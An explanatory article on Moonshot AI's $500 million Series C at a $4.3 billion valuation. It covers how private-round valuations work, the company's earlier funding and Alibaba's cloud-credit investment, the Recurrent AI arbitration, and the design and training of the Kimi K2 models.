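# Moonshot AI's $500 million funding round at a $4.3 billion valuation

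## What Moonshot AI is, and how a private funding round is priced

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, under the name Kimi. On 31 December 2025 the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. The investment firm IDG Capital led the round with $150 million. According to TechNode's English summary of the story (2025), Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the money would go into computing power and training the next model, Kimi K3.

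### The company

Yang founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University in Beijing. A company profile in The Wire China (2025) lists another Tsinghua graduate, Zhang Yutao, as a fourth founder. The company's Chinese name means "Dark Side of the Moon", after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is the name Yang uses in English.

A new AI company has little to show investors except its people, and Yang had a strong record as a researcher. He finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, after four years, and also worked at Google and Meta. He is best known for two papers on language models. Transformer-XL let a model carry information from one stretch of text to the next, so it could use much longer passages. XLNet introduced a way to train a model to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders instead of always from left to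 right. Other researchers have cited XLNet more than 10,000 times. Back in China, Yang contributed to Pangu and Wudao, two of the country's earliest large models, as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* recounts.

Moonshot released its Kimi chatbot in October 2023. Kimi's selling point was that it could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at once, an ability close to the subject of Transformer-XL. The Chinese press soon grouped Moonshot with Zhipu (now also Z.ai), MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun as the "six AI tigers", a reference to the fast-growing "Asian tiger" economies of the late twentieth century.

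Moonshot earns money in two ways. Anyone can use the chatbot for free, but heavier users pay for a subscription. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* dates the current subscription model to September 2025. Software developers pay for the API (application programming interface), which lets their products send text to a Kimi model and get an answer back.

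Start-ups often report such income as annual recurring revenue, or ARR. A company that took in $2 million in subscriptions and usage fees last month multiplies that by twelve and reports an ARR of $24 million. No auditor has checked the figure, and the company may earn less than that over the year if customers leave.

### What the money buys

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that The Wire China puts at roughly four Latin letters or one Chinese character each. Developers pay for the tokens they send and the tokens they receive. In September 2025 Moonshot charged $3.10 per million tokens for its latest K2 model, against $11.25 for OpenAI's standard model; both figures appear to be the input and output prices added together. A year later Moonshot was charging much more, with Kimi K3.1 Pro priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as the software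 developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted. At those rates, a request that sends a 100,000-token document and gets a 10,000-token report costs 30 cents.

The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Outlook Business describes the parameter count as a rough measure of scale and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret for their top systems. The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters users can download and adapt. Users can also run these models on their own machines, within the terms of the licence. People often call such models "open source", though a developer can publish the weights without the training data. Openness has a commercial drawback, since another firm with enough chips can host the model and compete with its maker for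 API customers.

Kimi's recent models are mixture-of-experts models. Much of the network is split into many blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. A model might have 200 billion parameters in total but use only 10 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. The machine running it still needs enough memory for all 200 billion, but does only as much arithmetic per token as it would for a far smaller model.

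That arithmetic is the main cost of training, and engineers count it in FLOPs, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four.

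Training the model with 10 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. If one AI chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand chips would finish in about 17 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $830,000. Making both the active parameters and the training text ten times larger would multiply the computation by a hundred and raise the bill to $83 million. The rule covers only the main training run, and it somewhat undercounts the computation when the passages are very long. Failed attempts, smaller experiments, later rounds of training and serving customers all add to the cost.

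Companies can get more out of a limited supply of chips through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, accepts that distillation can be legitimate. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026) outlines the dispute over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

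### How a round sets a valuation

A young company that spends more than it earns pays for its chips by selling new shares. Start-ups label these sales by letter in order, so a Series C normally follows a Series A and a Series B, although many companies hold extra rounds in between. In Chinese business usage this private fundraising is the "primary market", and the stock exchange is the secondary one. (Elsewhere "primary market" covers every sale of new shares, including an initial public offering, or IPO, in which a company first sells shares on an exchange.)

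A hypothetical company has 80 million shares, held by its founders and staff, and needs to raise $100 million. After some bargaining, an investor agrees to a pre-money valuation of $400 million, which is what the company is worth before the investment, or $5 a share. The investor's $100 million buys 20 million new shares, bringing the total to 100 million shares worth $500 million. This $500 million is the post-money valuation, which always equals the pre-money valuation plus the sum raised, because the company now also has the cash. The investor's stake is the sum invested divided by the post-money valuation, here 20%.

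Two years later the business has done well and needs $250 million. New investors accept a pre-money valuation of $1 billion, or $10 for each of the 100 million existing shares, and receive 25 million new shares.

| Holder | Shares | After the first round, at $5 | After the second round, at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 80 million | 80%, $400 million | 64%, $800 million |
| First investor | 20 million | 20%, $100 million | 16%, $200 million |
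| Second investors | 25 million | none | 20%, $250 million |
| Whole company | | $500 million | $1.25 billion |

The founders' stake fell from 80% to 64% because the company issued new shares, which is called dilution. They sold none of their own shares, and their holding has doubled in value on paper. Dilution hurts existing shareholders when the price per share doesn't rise enough to offset it.

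Newspapers could correctly report the valuation in the table's second round as $1 billion or $1.25 billion, depending on whether they include the new money. The post-money valuation rose to 2.5 times its previous level while the share price only doubled, because part of the increase is the new investors' cash. When a company often raises large sums, successive headline valuations therefore overstate early shareholders' gains.

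### A price between a few parties

In a private round, a handful of investors negotiate the price once, for a small part of the company, using accounts that outsiders cannot see. The valuation then applies that price to every other share, including those that were not for sale. On a stock exchange, by contrast, thousands of people with different opinions trade a company's shares every day, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell.

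Investor demand offers some check on the price. A round is oversubscribed when investors offer more money than the company set out to raise. Yang described Moonshot's Series C as significantly oversubscribed, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). But some of that demand came from existing shareholders, including the technology groups Alibaba and Tencent. Existing shareholders who buy more have mixed motives, because a higher price makes the new shares more expensive but also raises the value, on paper, of the shares they already own.

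A subtler difficulty is that the shares are not all alike. Investors in venture-backed companies usually get preferred shares, which convert into ordinary ones if things go well and carry extra rights if things go badly. Suppose the second investors in the invented company have the right to get their $250 million back before anyone else is paid. If a buyer later acquires the company for $250 million, those investors get all of it, despite holding only 20% of the shares, and the founders get nothing. An ordinary share without that right cannot be worth the full $10, but the $1.25 billion valuation counts it at that price.

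Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, tried to measure the effect by pricing each class of share separately at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the share terms from legal filings. By their estimates, reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and ordinary shares were overvalued by an average of 56%.

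Their leading example is the payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares and options gave a valuation of $6 billion, which the financial press reported as Square's worth. But the buyers had been promised at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. When Square went public a year later at $9, it had to give them enough extra shares to make up the difference, at the expense of all the other shareholders. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the company's fair value at the time of the private round was $2.2 billion. They also found that generous terms can raise a company's reported valuation while its fair value falls. In 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX raised its reported valuation by 36% by promising new investors twice their money back. They estimated that its fair value had fallen by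 67%.

These percentages do not apply directly to Moonshot. They come from American companies of the 2010s and depend on a pricing model's estimate of "fair value", which rests on its own assumptions. Protection against a bad outcome also adds less to a share's value when that outcome is unlikely. A similar estimate for Moonshot would require the terms of its Series C shares, which TechNode and The Decoder do not give. The parent company, at the top of a chain that runs through Hong Kong, is registered in the Cayman Islands. If the Series C investors got special rights, as such investors usually do, Moonshot's ordinary shares were worth less than the $4.3 billion valuation implied, though it is harder to guess how much less.

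### Where the figures come from

LatePost became known for exclusive stories about China's big technology companies. It publishes largely through WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and the business magazine Caijing owns a minority stake in it. Its chief editor said the newsroom had 14 reporters and editors in an undated Telum Media interview, *Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*.

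Small outlets of this sort matter because a private company does not have to tell the public what it earns or who owns it. As of September 2025, Moonshot had disclosed no financial results, and it declined to comment on the Series C report. Reporters therefore depend on anonymous sources and leaked letters to staff. A leaked letter is decent evidence of what a founder told employees but weaker evidence that the figures in it are right, especially since a founder who writes to a few hundred people at the close of a funding round can expect outsiders to read it too.

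Pandaily's *Kimi Raises $500M in Series C, Cash Reserves Exceed RMB 10 Billion* draws on both kinds of source. It attributes the $500 million and the company's cash reserves to Yang's letter. It attributes the lead investor's name and the $4.3 billion valuation, which it specifies as post-money, to unnamed people familiar with the deal.

Later reports soon obscured where the story came from. The South China Morning Post credited LatePost in an article republished by The Star, *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI, one of China’s leading ‘AI Tigers,’ raises $500M* (2026) then named the South China Morning Post as the first to report the round and said the newspaper had seen the letter. Most of the coverage went back to a single Chinese article, but a reader who found the same valuation in all these places could easily mistake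 it for several confirmations.

The far larger valuation of July 2026, $35 billion, is similarly sourced. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) attributes the figure to unnamed people familiar with the matter and converts it into Singapore dollars in its headline. Moonshot's spokesperson did not reply to a request for comment.

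## The first investors and the slowdown, 2023 to 2024

Moonshot raised about $1.3 billion in its first year and a half, more than twice what it would raise in the Series C. It then went 16 months without a new round.

### The rounds before the Series C

Moonshot was worth $300 million when it got its first funding in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024). The size of that round is usually given as $60 million, but Mugglehead's *Alibaba leads largest-ever funding round for a Chinese AI startup* gives that as the total raised by Recurrent AI, a company Yang had co-founded earlier. Someone may have attributed one company's figure to the other.

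In February 2024, when Moonshot was less than a year old, Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion. TechNode's *Moonshot AI $3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) lists the venture firm Sequoia China (now HongShan), the delivery group Meituan and the social media company Xiaohongshu among the other investors. Business Post's *Alibaba joins AI arms race in leading $1 billion Moonshot funding round* adds Monolith Management, an existing shareholder, and says the valuation rose eightfold to $2.5 billion. Early shareholders gained less than that, because The Information, a technology news site, put the valuation before the new investment at about $1.5 billion. If the 2023 valuation of $300 million included the money raised in that round, the price per share rose about fivefold.

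Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and the venture firm Gaorong Capital invested that August in a round of more than $300 million that Alibaba also joined. Reports give Moonshot's valuation as either $3 billion or $3.3 billion, probably because some exclude the new money and others include it. The Information had described talks with Tencent at $3 billion "before the investment", and adding the new $300 million gives $3.3 billion. On those figures, the share price had risen 20% since February.

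| Round | Sum raised | Pre-money | Post-money | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $60 million (doubtful) | not known | $300 million, if post-money | Backers before February 2024 included HongShan, Monolith and Meituan |
| February 2024 | more than $1 billion | about $1.5 billion | about $2.5 billion | Alibaba (lead), Monolith, HongShan, Meituan, Xiaohongshu |
| August 2024 | more than $300 million | about $3 billion | about $3.3 billion | Tencent, Gaorong, Alibaba |

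TechNode had already reported by 11 December 2024 that the last of these rounds took place in August. The Next Web (2026) instead dates it to December 2024, which would shorten the gap before the Series C to a year.

### Alibaba as shareholder and supplier

The best evidence for any of these deals comes from Alibaba, the biggest buyer. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* records an investment of about $0.8 billion in Moonshot preferred stock, for about 36% of the company. Unlike an anonymous source, Alibaba is a listed company and has to answer for such figures.

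Dividing Alibaba's $0.8 billion by its 36% stake gives a valuation of $2.2 billion. Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot* did the same calculation and found the result similar to the $2.5 billion reported in the press. But at $2.5 billion, Alibaba's money should have bought only 32%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even $0.85 billion for 35.5% implies a valuation of less than $2.4 billion. Perhaps Alibaba bought some of its shares more cheaply, as the annual report gives a total for the fiscal year to March 2024, which could cover more than one purchase. Or the press valuation may have included shares that Moonshot had set aside for staff but not yet issued.

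Just under half of the $0.8 billion came as credits for Alibaba's cloud computing service rather than cash, two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times, whose article appears on Futu as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Alibaba declined to comment. Microsoft and Amazon had made comparable investments by transferring cash to a start-up that agreed to spend it on their servers. One of the newspaper's sources said Alibaba instead put the money in an escrow account, where it is held for a set purpose, and could count it as revenue for its cloud business.

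So the "$1 billion round" probably brought Moonshot about $600 million in cash. It may have been less, because Xiaohongshu was then offering AI start-ups promotion on its app in exchange for shares, though it is unclear whether Moonshot accepted such an offer.

Moonshot cannot use credits to pay salaries or rent chips from a cheaper supplier, and the value of the credits depends on what Alibaba charges. If Moonshot received $400 million in credits and Alibaba's prices were 25% above another provider's, the credits would buy computing that Moonshot could have bought elsewhere for $320 million. Alibaba would in effect have paid a total of $720 million for its shares. If those shares were 32% of the company, the true valuation would be $2.25 billion.

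The example assumes that another provider had the chips. That was doubtful in 2024, since the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and few Chinese companies owned them in large numbers. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," one Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times, adding that a cluster of 10,000 processors, which Alibaba had, was very hard to get. The credits may well have been worth their face value to a company that wanted to train large models immediately. But foreign investors had largely withdrawn, and a person with knowledge of the deals said that dependence on China's internet groups left start-ups with less power to negotiate the price of cloud services.

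Alibaba had reasons to pay this way. Its cloud business had averaged only single-digit quarterly growth since 2022, and in November 2023 it cancelled a plan to list that business separately. It had also bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before the export rules tightened, and these would lose value once Nvidia released better ones. By the end of 2024, the cloud unit had more than 230,000 Nvidia AI chips and 450,000 Chinese ones, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025). Renting chips to Moonshot brought in revenue, and Alibaba also got shares in the company.

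Alibaba has conflicting interests in Moonshot, because it gains as a shareholder if Moonshot finds ways to use less computing but gains as a supplier if Moonshot uses more. It also depended less on Moonshot's success because it held stakes in Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. None of this shows that Alibaba overcharged Moonshot, and the cloud prices in the deal are not public. But these other interests make the February valuation a less straightforward measure of what a disinterested buyer would have paid. Alibaba's role as a supplier came up again in 2026, in the controversy over the chips behind Kimi K3.

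### A chatbot for long documents

When investors backed Moonshot in early 2024, its consumer app, Kimi, was known for accepting long inputs. That March, Moonshot began testing a version that could take 2 million Chinese characters at once, ten times the original limit and enough for several long novels. A student or an analyst could give it a stack of documents and ask questions about all of them.

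In February 2024 the Kimi app ranked third among Chinese AI products by traffic, according to the web analytics firm Similarweb, and its average daily users had risen by 101.9%. TechNode calls that a year-on-year increase, but Kimi had not existed a year earlier, so the comparison is more likely with the month before. On 20 March a phrase about soaring "Kimi concept stocks" was trending on the social network Weibo. Moonshot was private, so people bought shares in listed companies that seemed connected to it.

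A day later, Kimi went down for two days because too many people were using it, and Moonshot apologised. Long inputs make such failures more likely because the model has to process the whole input before it can begin to answer, and a full-length input is about 2 million tokens, compared with a few dozen for an ordinary question. By May, Moonshot was selling priority access during busy periods in six plans, from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan for a year.

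Moonshot also spent heavily on advertising to win users, which Alibaba's cloud credits could not pay for. It is hard to make money from a free chatbot. If each new user costs 10 yuan in advertising and one in fifty buys the 399-yuan plan (the advertising cost and the share of buyers are invented), a million new users cost 10 million yuan and bring in about 8 million. Moonshot must also pay for the computing used by the 980,000 who don't buy the plan.

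Kimi ranked third in China by monthly active users in August 2024, according to the tracking site aicpb.com, and late that year Yang said it had more than 36 million monthly users. By June 2025 it had fallen to seventh. DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had drawn enormous attention with a free reasoning model released in January 2025. Kimi's position was weak even without that competition, because people could easily switch chatbots, other developers could also extend the length of their inputs, and advertising brought people to the app without giving them much reason to stay.

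### The Recurrent AI dispute

While Kimi was still near the top of the rankings, some of Yang's earlier backers sought a larger share of its success. In 2016, Yang and Zhang Yutao, now Moonshot's chief technology officer, had co-founded Recurrent AI, which makes AI software for marketing and customer service. When they set up Moonshot in 2023, Recurrent received 9.5% of the new company's original shares.

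In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors brought a case against Yang and Zhang at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre. They claimed that the two had started Moonshot and raised money for it without first getting the investors' consent. A private tribunal decides such cases, usually behind closed doors, so most of what is known comes from leaks and the parties' public statements. TechNode names the five investors as GSR Ventures, Jingya Capital, Boyu Capital, Huashan Capital and Wanyu Capital. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* also counts Recurrent itself among the claimants. David Morrison, a lawyer at MinterEllison acting for the two founders, replied that the claim had no legal or factual basis, according to TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024).

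The angriest part of the quarrel concerned Zhang Yutong, a former GSR partner who had invested in Recurrent in 2016 and reportedly helped bring Alibaba into Moonshot's February 2024 round. On 5 December 2024 GSR's managing partner, Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu), accused her on social media of hiding that she held 9 million Moonshot shares, or 14% of the company, which was more than Recurrent had received. Zhu said that hiding it broke her fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put the interests of GSR's investors and Recurrent's shareholders before her own, and that GSR had dismissed her for it.

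Sun (2024) reports in *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* that Zhu also said Recurrent had developed the Moonshot project internally for more than two years, and that its board did not sign the resolution approving the split until January 2024. Zhu thought even that approval could be challenged because Zhang Yutong had a conflict of interest as a director.

Yang gave a different account in a post that month, which DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026) summarises. He said he had agreed the separation with Recurrent's chief executive, Chen Qicong, in February 2023. By his account, Recurrent got its Moonshot shares for free, and he gave up half his own stake in Recurrent without payment. He also helped Recurrent sell some of its Moonshot shares when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank left it short of cash. He said Recurrent's board had signed the necessary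 resolution, and he defended Zhang Yutong's shares as payment for her long-term work as a co-founder. Sina's *追踪｜杨植麟“另起炉灶”之争，月之暗面未明之事* (2026) cites a person close to Moonshot as saying she would need four years to earn them in full.

Both sides accept that Recurrent's board approved the split, but they disagree about whether the approval came in time and whether the people giving it knew enough. The date Zhu gives for the approval, January 2024, weakens Yang's position because Moonshot had by then existed for ten months and was about to close its largest round. Zhu's objection to the vote is also questionable, because Recurrent's own lawyers later wrote that Zhang Yutong had resigned as a director in 2022. It is hard to see how her conflict as a director could invalidate a resolution signed two years later.

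By February 2025 both sides in the arbitration had paid their fees and the tribunal was in place, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). Yang had offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted. Zhu had said that he mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and did not care about the shares. But Recurrent and its investors later asked for compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares, on top of the 9.5% Recurrent had received.

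In March 2026 Recurrent's lawyers escalated the dispute with a letter to Moonshot's investors. The letter, which Reuters saw, alleged that servers holding important language-model data had gone to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission in April 2023, and that someone had deleted other data on Zhang Yutao's instructions in September 2024 (*Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder*, AsiaOne, 2026). It offered no evidence, and Reuters could not verify the claims. By October 2026 the two sides were in settlement talks, with no sign that a deal was close.

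One person put the value of the compensation at more than $700 million, based on a $30 billion valuation in June 2026. An undiluted 10.5% stake would be worth $3.15 billion at that valuation, while $700 million is about 2.3% of the company. Dilution has therefore reduced the original stake to little more than a fifth of its initial percentage.

### Sixteen months without a round

Caixin Global dates Yang's letter announcing the Series C to 31 December 2025, 16 months after the Tencent round. The dispute is the most dramatic explanation for the gap, and The Next Web says it briefly stalled the company's "narrative". An unresolved claim to a large block of shares would worry any new investor, especially in the first months, when nobody outside could tell how big the claim might become. But the dispute cannot have ruled out investment, because the case was still open when investors put in $500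 million and when they paid far higher prices in 2026.

A simpler possibility is that Moonshot did not need the money. In his letter, Yang put the company's cash at more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) after the Series C. Subtracting the new $500 million leaves around $900 million. That is surprisingly high, because the earlier rounds seem to have raised only about $960 million in cash, excluding cloud credits. Moonshot can hardly have trained models, advertised and paid its staff for almost two years on the difference. Either it had other income or funding that the press missed, or the reported figures use different definitions of cash. Even if it had well under $900 million before the round, Moonshot would have been in no hurry to raise more.

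It would also have been a bad time to sell. Moonshot's main product, its chatbot, was falling in the rankings from early 2025, and the groups with the most money to invest in Chinese AI, including Alibaba and Tencent, were already shareholders. A lower price would have embarrassed them as well as Yang. He had enough money to wait until he had something better to show, which is the most convincing explanation for the delay. The price he eventually got was only modestly higher. Subtracting the $500 million raised from the Series C's $4.3 billion valuation gives a pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion, about 15% above the post-money valuation of August 2024. The share price had risen by more than that in the six months between Alibaba's round and Tencent's.

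## Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking, 2025: the models that brought investors back

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. Moonshot changed course within weeks. It cut its advertising, stopped updating its K1 series, and assigned its staff and chips to work on basic algorithms and a new model, Kimi K2. It also decided to publish K2's weights.

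### The turn away from advertising

Moonshot had spent the previous winter on marketing. Liu Mo (2026), an independent writer whom the company allowed to spend 100 hours in its offices, describes a meeting on Christmas Eve 2024 where about twenty young employees presented plans for advertising, publicity and user growth until 4 a.m. The advertising budget was tens of millions of yuan a month. One employee had revised the plan for the Lunar New Year holiday six times, and the founders still wanted something better. A month later, everyone was talking about DeepSeek and the plan no longer mattered.

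Staff can challenge the founders at an annual meeting in March, and in 2025 nearly all their questions were about DeepSeek. Recruiters asked what to tell candidates who had offers from both companies. Some engineers were happier, because R1's success meant that a little-known Chinese company could win respect worldwide with a good model. "In a way, DeepSeek saved us," one of them told Liu Mo. That was easier to say after Moonshot had recovered, as it had by the time the article appeared in March 2026.

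But reports from early 2025 confirm the change. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* reports that Moonshot paused advertising on several Android channels and dropped its outside advertising platforms. TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (2025) gives a flattering reason: enthusiasm for DeepSeek was bringing Kimi new users for free. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because Kimi had fallen to seventh place among Chinese chatbots by June. Moonshot was also losing an expensive contest with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which a start-up could not outspend. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 100 million monthly users by late 2024, according to KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China’s next “DeepSeek moment?”*.

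Moonshot had released its own reasoning model, K1.5, on the same day as R1. It kept the weights private, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and K1.5 got far less attention. A Moonshot developer explained the switch to open weights in a blog post, which Kellogg (2025) quotes in translation in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*. The first reason was reputation, since a closed K2 would have attracted much less discussion. The second was help from outside programmers, who produced a version for Apple computers and a compressed one within 24 hours of the release. The third was that publishing the weights forces a company to make the model itself good, because it can't rely on the dozens of models and hand-built workflows that a closed chatbot can hide.

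The licence lets businesses use K2 commercially with few restrictions. Willison quotes one, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". This gave Moonshot cheap publicity just after it had stopped buying advertisements.

### A larger relative of DeepSeek-V3

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. The technical report *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

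K2's design comes largely from DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. Liu Shaowei, a Moonshot engineer, writes that the team tested many alternatives before training and that none beat DeepSeek's architecture. K2 would already be much larger than V3 and use an unproven training method, so the engineers did not want to add a third risk. V3's costs were also about as much as Moonshot could afford.

Within those limits, the engineers made two main changes. First, they raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 while still selecting eight for each token, which increased the total parameter count from 671 billion to 1.04 trillion. In small trials, Bai and colleagues found that using a model with 48 times as many experts as it uses at once, rather than eight times as many, cut the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of 1.69. The extra experts need more memory, so to compensate,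 the engineers halved the number of attention heads (the components that let each token draw on information from earlier ones) from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 would have lowered the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have increased the computation needed to run K2 on a 128,000-token input by 83%.

The team also tried to get more out of its training text. A model learns less each time it sees the same page, so Moonshot had another language model rewrite factual material in different styles. On a test of short factual questions, an early version of K2 scored 23.8% after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. In the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text no more than twice.

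### How Muon works, and why it became unstable

The unproven training method was Muon, an optimizer. At each small step of training, the computer calculates a gradient, which measures whether the model's error rises or falls as each weight increases, and how fast. The optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights.

AdamW, the usual optimizer, updates each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the weight's recent gradients and divides that by their typical size, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some patterns in the list more than others, and its singular values measure how much. A gradient matrix typically has a few large singular values and many small ones. Muon makes them all equal, a step known as orthogonalization.

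A gradient matrix with rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) is the sum of two patterns. In one, all four entries move together, with a singular value of 2. In the other, the two diagonal entries rise while the other two fall, with a singular value of 0.2. On its first step, AdamW would divide each entry by its own size and produce a matrix of four ones, which contains only the stronger pattern. Muon gives both patterns a singular value of 1, producing a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model therefore also learns from the weaker pattern, which may reflect something that appears rarely in the training text.

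For a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns, each step of Moonshot's version is:

1. M = μ × (previous M) + G, where G is the new gradient and μ sets how much of the past to keep.
2. O = orthogonalized M × 0.2 × √max(n, m), which makes the step about as large as AdamW's.
3. New W = W − η × (O + λW), where η is the learning rate and λ slightly shrinks the weights.

Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the orthogonalization with the Newton–Schulz method, a short series of matrix multiplications.

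In Moonshot's earlier experiments with a 16-billion-parameter model called Moonlight, Muon clearly outperformed AdamW with the same data and computation. That matters to a company short of chips and good training text. But nobody had tried Muon on a model of K2's size, and a problem soon appeared in its attention mechanism.

An attention head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, or logit, and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. The conversion is exponential, so a token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much attention. Once scores reach the hundreds, nearly all the attention can go to a single token, and a small change in the weights may move it to a different one. The model's error can then jump, and sometimes training never recovers.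 In a trial with 9 billion active parameters, the highest scores under Muon soon passed 1,000.

To explain this, Bai and colleagues hypothesize that because Muon pushes on every pattern with equal strength, its updates may be more likely to line up with patterns that the weights already stretch, and so stretch them further. Attention makes this worse by multiplying two matrices, one for queries and one for keys. If the largest singular value of each triples, the scores can grow ninefold.

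### The clipping method

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score S in each attention head after every training step. If S exceeds a threshold τ, set at 100 for K2, QK-Clip multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ, where γ = τ/S. The score depends on the product of the two, so it is multiplied by γ. For example, if a head's highest score reaches 400, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5. QK-Clip then halves both sets of weights, which brings the score for the same input down to 100.

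In DeepSeek's design, all the heads in a layer share part of the key. Changing that part to lower one head's scores would affect the others, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ. The design also ruled out a common alternative, keeping every query and key at a standard size, because the model never computes its keys in full when it runs. Capping the scores directly was possible, but the query-key products used to compute them could still have grown.

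Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip "MuonClip". K2's training run had about 230,000 steps, and 12.7% of the attention heads hit the threshold at least once in the first 70,000. After that, the scores fell below 100 by themselves and the clipping was inactive for the rest of the run. The training error showed no sudden jumps. Moonshot also trained two small models, one with a much stricter threshold of 30 and one with no clipping, and found practically no difference in quality.

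Nobody trained a second K2 without clipping to see whether it would fail, which would have been expensive. Still, other developers have since adopted the method. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large mixture-of-experts model, reports the same threshold of 100 in the main training run, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes built-in support for MuonClip in widely used training software.

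### Training K2 to use tools

Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. People rarely write down such work in full, so Moonshot had little to train on and generated its own examples. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and used models to create over 20,000 more. Other models simulated the tools' responses and the users who set the tasks. A judge model checked each attempt against a list of requirements, and Moonshot kept only the successful attempts as training data. For programming, Moonshot used real environments in which K2's code had to pass tests.

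K2's results were strong for mid-2025. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software faults, K2 fixed 65.8% in a single attempt. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 38.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 54.6%, while Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Moonshot ran all these models without extended reasoning, which suited K2 because it had no reasoning mode. On LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models in July, after about 3,000 votes. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Wire China that K2 was "most importantly not sycophantic" and would push back in ways other models didn't.

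K2 was much weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where it scored 4.7%. An update in September doubled its maximum input length from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens (Willison, 2025, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*). But K2 still could not reason at length before it answered.

### K2 Thinking

Moonshot added that ability with K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. It has K2's architecture but can reason between tool calls. For example, it can search for a figure, notice that two sources disagree, look for a third and then run a calculation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) reports that the model can make 200 to 300 calls in sequence while staying on task. Moonshot put the limit for earlier models at 30 to 50.

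Long sequences of calls are hard because errors accumulate. If every call had a 99% chance of success and a single mistake ruined the task, an agent would complete 300 calls only 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed 74% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so they don't need to be this reliable, but small gains in reliability still make much longer tasks possible.

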